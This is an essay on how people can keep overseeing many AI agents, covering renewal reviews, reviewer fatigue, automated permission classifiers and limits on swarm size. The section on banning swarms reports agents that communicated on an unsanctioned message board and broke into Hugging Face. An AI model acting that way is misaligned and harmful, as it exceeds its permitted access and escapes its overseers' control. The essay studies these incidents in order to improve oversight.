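For the other 110, a short extension that the system labels "not reviewed" is better than a full renewal. Both keep the agents running, but a full renewal would be recorded as an approval even though nobody had reviewed the agent, and a later reviewer could take it as evidence of a good history.

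### Expired programs in the United States Congress

Congress has long authorized funding for many federal programs only up to a certain year, which is supposed to make lawmakers look at each program again. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 such authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion in funding for that year. Another 308 were due to expire before the year ended.

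These dates have little force. A separate law usually creates the program, and the expired authorization is mainly guidance about how much money the program should get. House and Senate rules can block funding that lacks a current authorization, but Congress has often waived or suspended them, so the programs continue by default.

The Congressional Budget Office (2023) counted 1,108 expired authorizations, 428 of them linked to $510 billion. Over the next three years, the count rose by 31%, while the linked funding fell slightly. The budget office couldn't determine how much money went to 869 of the 1,326 authorizations that had expired by fiscal 2025, and some may have received none. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026), which calls these "zombie programs," therefore goes too far in describing all 1,326 as funded.

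A program can gradually lose its purpose without anyone having to decide what to do about it. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, gives the example of the Presidential Election Campaign Fund. The fund holds more than $400 million, but no candidate has used it since 2016, and Congress has neither reformed it nor redirected the money.

Overload probably explains only part of the backlog. Lawmakers also disagree about what a new authorization should contain, and they can change a program's budget every year without passing one. An expired authorization therefore doesn't prove that nobody has looked at the program.

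Annual funding laws work differently, because agencies must stop much of their work when their funding expires. A lapse in October 2025 caused a 43-day shutdown. To prevent shutdowns, Congress often passes a continuing resolution, a single law that temporarily extends funding for many agencies, mostly at existing levels. Most agencies that depend on annual funding were operating under one when the budget office prepared its preliminary count in January 2026. So Congress lets expiry dates pass when they have no consequence, but tends to extend everything at once when the consequences are severe. A principal with a "renew all" button could easily extend every agent's authorization in the same way.

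### State sunset commissions

Some US states combine expiry dates with a staffed review. In Texas, most state agencies cease to exist on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. The rule covers about 130 agencies, so about 11 come up for review in an average year, compared with the 308 congressional authorizations due to expire in 2026. Staff at the state's Sunset Advisory Commission study each agency before the deadline and recommend whether to keep, change or abolish it. Lawmakers keep most agencies, often with changes, but they have abolished or merged dozens since the late 1970s.

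Even this system can end in a group extension. In 2017, during a dispute over other legislation, Texas lawmakers ended their regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and four other agencies. The governor called a special session, and lawmakers extended all five. Letting the medical board lapse was never realistic, because doctors needed a licensing board.

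A principal can copy the staggered dates and the work done before each deadline, but not the interval between renewals, because an agent's goal can go out of date within weeks. The principal should also arrange a substitute for any agent the firm can't do without. Otherwise the threat to end that agent's mandate isn't credible.

### Capping each reviewer's load

Current proposals for AI agents mostly try to prevent the backlog. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, recommends the cap on review load described earlier. Agents would slow down or pause above the cap, because overloaded reviewers can stop checking properly long before any failure gets through. The framework therefore also suggests tracking how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent and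 how many planted errors they catch.

The framework also suggests a way to set the cap. Reviewers with ample time judge a set of past cases, and the organization compares their results with what reviewers catch at normal load. The gap shows how many faults reviewers miss because of the workload. The framework is meant for action approvals, but the same comparison would work for renewals.

The main drawback is that paused agents produce nothing. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which gives some idea of how much interruptions reduce output. But those users may have been more productive anyway, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value. The figure also relates to stops for approving actions, which can come many times a day. A weekly renewal interrupts an agent much less, as long as the wait is short.

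The cost of idle agents also gives the principal a reason to hire another reviewer. In the opening example, ten paused agents lose $2,000 of work a week, and reviewing them would take 5 hours, so a second reviewer would be worth up to $400 an hour. Without a cap, the overload causes no visible loss until a fault does damage, so nobody sees a reason to pay for more review.

A principal who can raise the cap in a busy week will probably do so, much as Congress waives its own rules. Someone else should have to agree to any increase, or the software should at least record it.

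### Letting agents earn more freedom

People can't approve every step of a long task, so some developers and safety researchers would have them concentrate on actions that are risky or hard to undo, and would relax approval requirements for an agent only after it has performed well. For renewals, this could mean moving a reliable agent from weekly to monthly review.

A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose an agent passes 52 weekly reviews in a row, and each review would catch 71% of the faults in that week's work. If the weeks are independent, the record shows with 95% confidence only that the agent goes wrong in fewer than about 8% of weeks. If its reviewers have grown complacent, that 8% limit is too low. The record also counts for less once the agent gets a new model or new powers.

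Proponents can answer part of this by relaxing review first where mistakes are easy to reverse, and by continuing random checks. Fifty agents with the same model, mandate and kind of work also build up a record much faster than one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* raises a similar idea, judging an agent over time like an apprentice, but adds that an AI can't be held answerable for what it does. The person who relaxed the review has to answer for the result, so relaxing it should be a separate renewal decision, not something an agent qualifies for automatically after a certain number of weeks without problems.

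### Designing around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to take overseers' needs as seriously as agents' capabilities, because oversight depends on attention and skill, which working with agents can erode. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long-running work. A reviewer who misses planted errors might get a break or retraining. Nobody should review an agent whose approval would benefit them, and employers should drop targets that reward people for approving more work.

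Some of these measures use up review time, which is already too short. A ten-minute break in every hour would leave the reviewer 500 minutes a week, enough for 16 half-hour reviews. If detection falls from 71% to 50% over twenty reviews, as guessed earlier, a tiring reviewer faced with twenty faulty mandates would catch about 12 and renew 8. A rested reviewer with time for 16 would catch about 11 and renew 5, leaving four unreviewed. If those four continued by default, nine faulty agents would keep working, which is no better than without breaks. If the four lapsed, only five would keep working. Breaks may therefore help only if unreviewed agents are stopped by default.

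Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools would help but not solve the problem, because people rarely study detailed explanations, the explanations can be wrong, and no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

They are similarly skeptical that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because of the training loop described earlier. A simpler objection for renewals is that an agent that does exactly as it was told could still be pursuing a goal the firm has dropped.

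Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers carries risks. Employers could use the data for performance evaluation, and reviewers could learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully.

### Replacing routine approval with automated checks

Anthropic has gone furthest in removing people from routine approvals. It argues that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than developers do. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

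A fair objection is that this removes a person who might have noticed something the classifier can't judge, though many users had already stopped reviewing requests. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks entirely. Anthropic reports that the classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions and takes this as evidence that it is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many blocked actions were harmful.

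Automated approval helps less than it might seem to when a principal has too many renewals. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day at ten seconds each would save about 83 minutes over a five-day week, almost enough for three half-hour renewals. Having fewer interruptions may matter more than the time saved. But agents that no longer stop for approval also run longer and do more, so the principal has more work to review at each renewal. The principal should spend the saved time on renewals before using it to start more agents.

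### Banning large swarms

Davenport would outlaw large swarms because he thinks people can oversee perhaps fewer than ten agents. He cites a series of incidents. In the best known, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

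The case for counting agents is that they can interact. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and 1,200 form 719,400. A principal who reviewed each agent's mandate separately could find nothing wrong and still miss what the agents were doing as a group.

But a limit of ten agents would forbid much useful work. The swarm that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000. Programmers exceed the limit too. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) describes Gas Town, a tool for running 20 to 30 coding agents. Its creator discourages people who run fewer than ten from using it.

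Davenport could reply that even the mathematical success raised an oversight question, because OpenAI couldn't rule out that its agents had used the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. He also rejects having agents monitor one another instead, which he says even its supporters at Google DeepMind admit is an unsolved problem.

Ten agents is still a poor legal limit, because a firm could evade it by giving one agent the work and powers of twenty. A thousand agents that can only read public documents and can't communicate may also be safer than five with access to a bank account. A rule that restricted communication and outside access as a swarm grew would address the incidents more directly, but it would be harder to enforce than a head count. That is the best argument for Davenport's version.

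### When a review requirement does harm

Ben Green questions whether requiring human review is a good idea. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that people mostly can't do what such policies ask of them, so the requirement creates a false sense of security and makes flawed systems look legitimate. The requirement also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility, since there is always a person who approved the result. Green writes about government decisions, but a principal who signs 1,000 renewals a week could give AI agents the same undeserved legitimacy.

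Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy, both in the White House's policy framework and in state legislation.

Even poor review catches something, and abolishing it could leave people with no protection. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, all of which would have gone through without any check. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewer. He also wants the public to review that case before the system goes into use. This moves the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, but it also creates another queue of approvals, which the institution could let become a formality too.

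A principal can apply the idea on a smaller scale by reserving review time before starting an agent. The reservation would state who will renew the mandate, how often, how long each review will take and what happens if a review is late. A reviewer whose time is already filled by weekly half-hour reviews of twenty agents would then have to end a mandate, review an agent less often or find another reviewer before starting a twenty-first.
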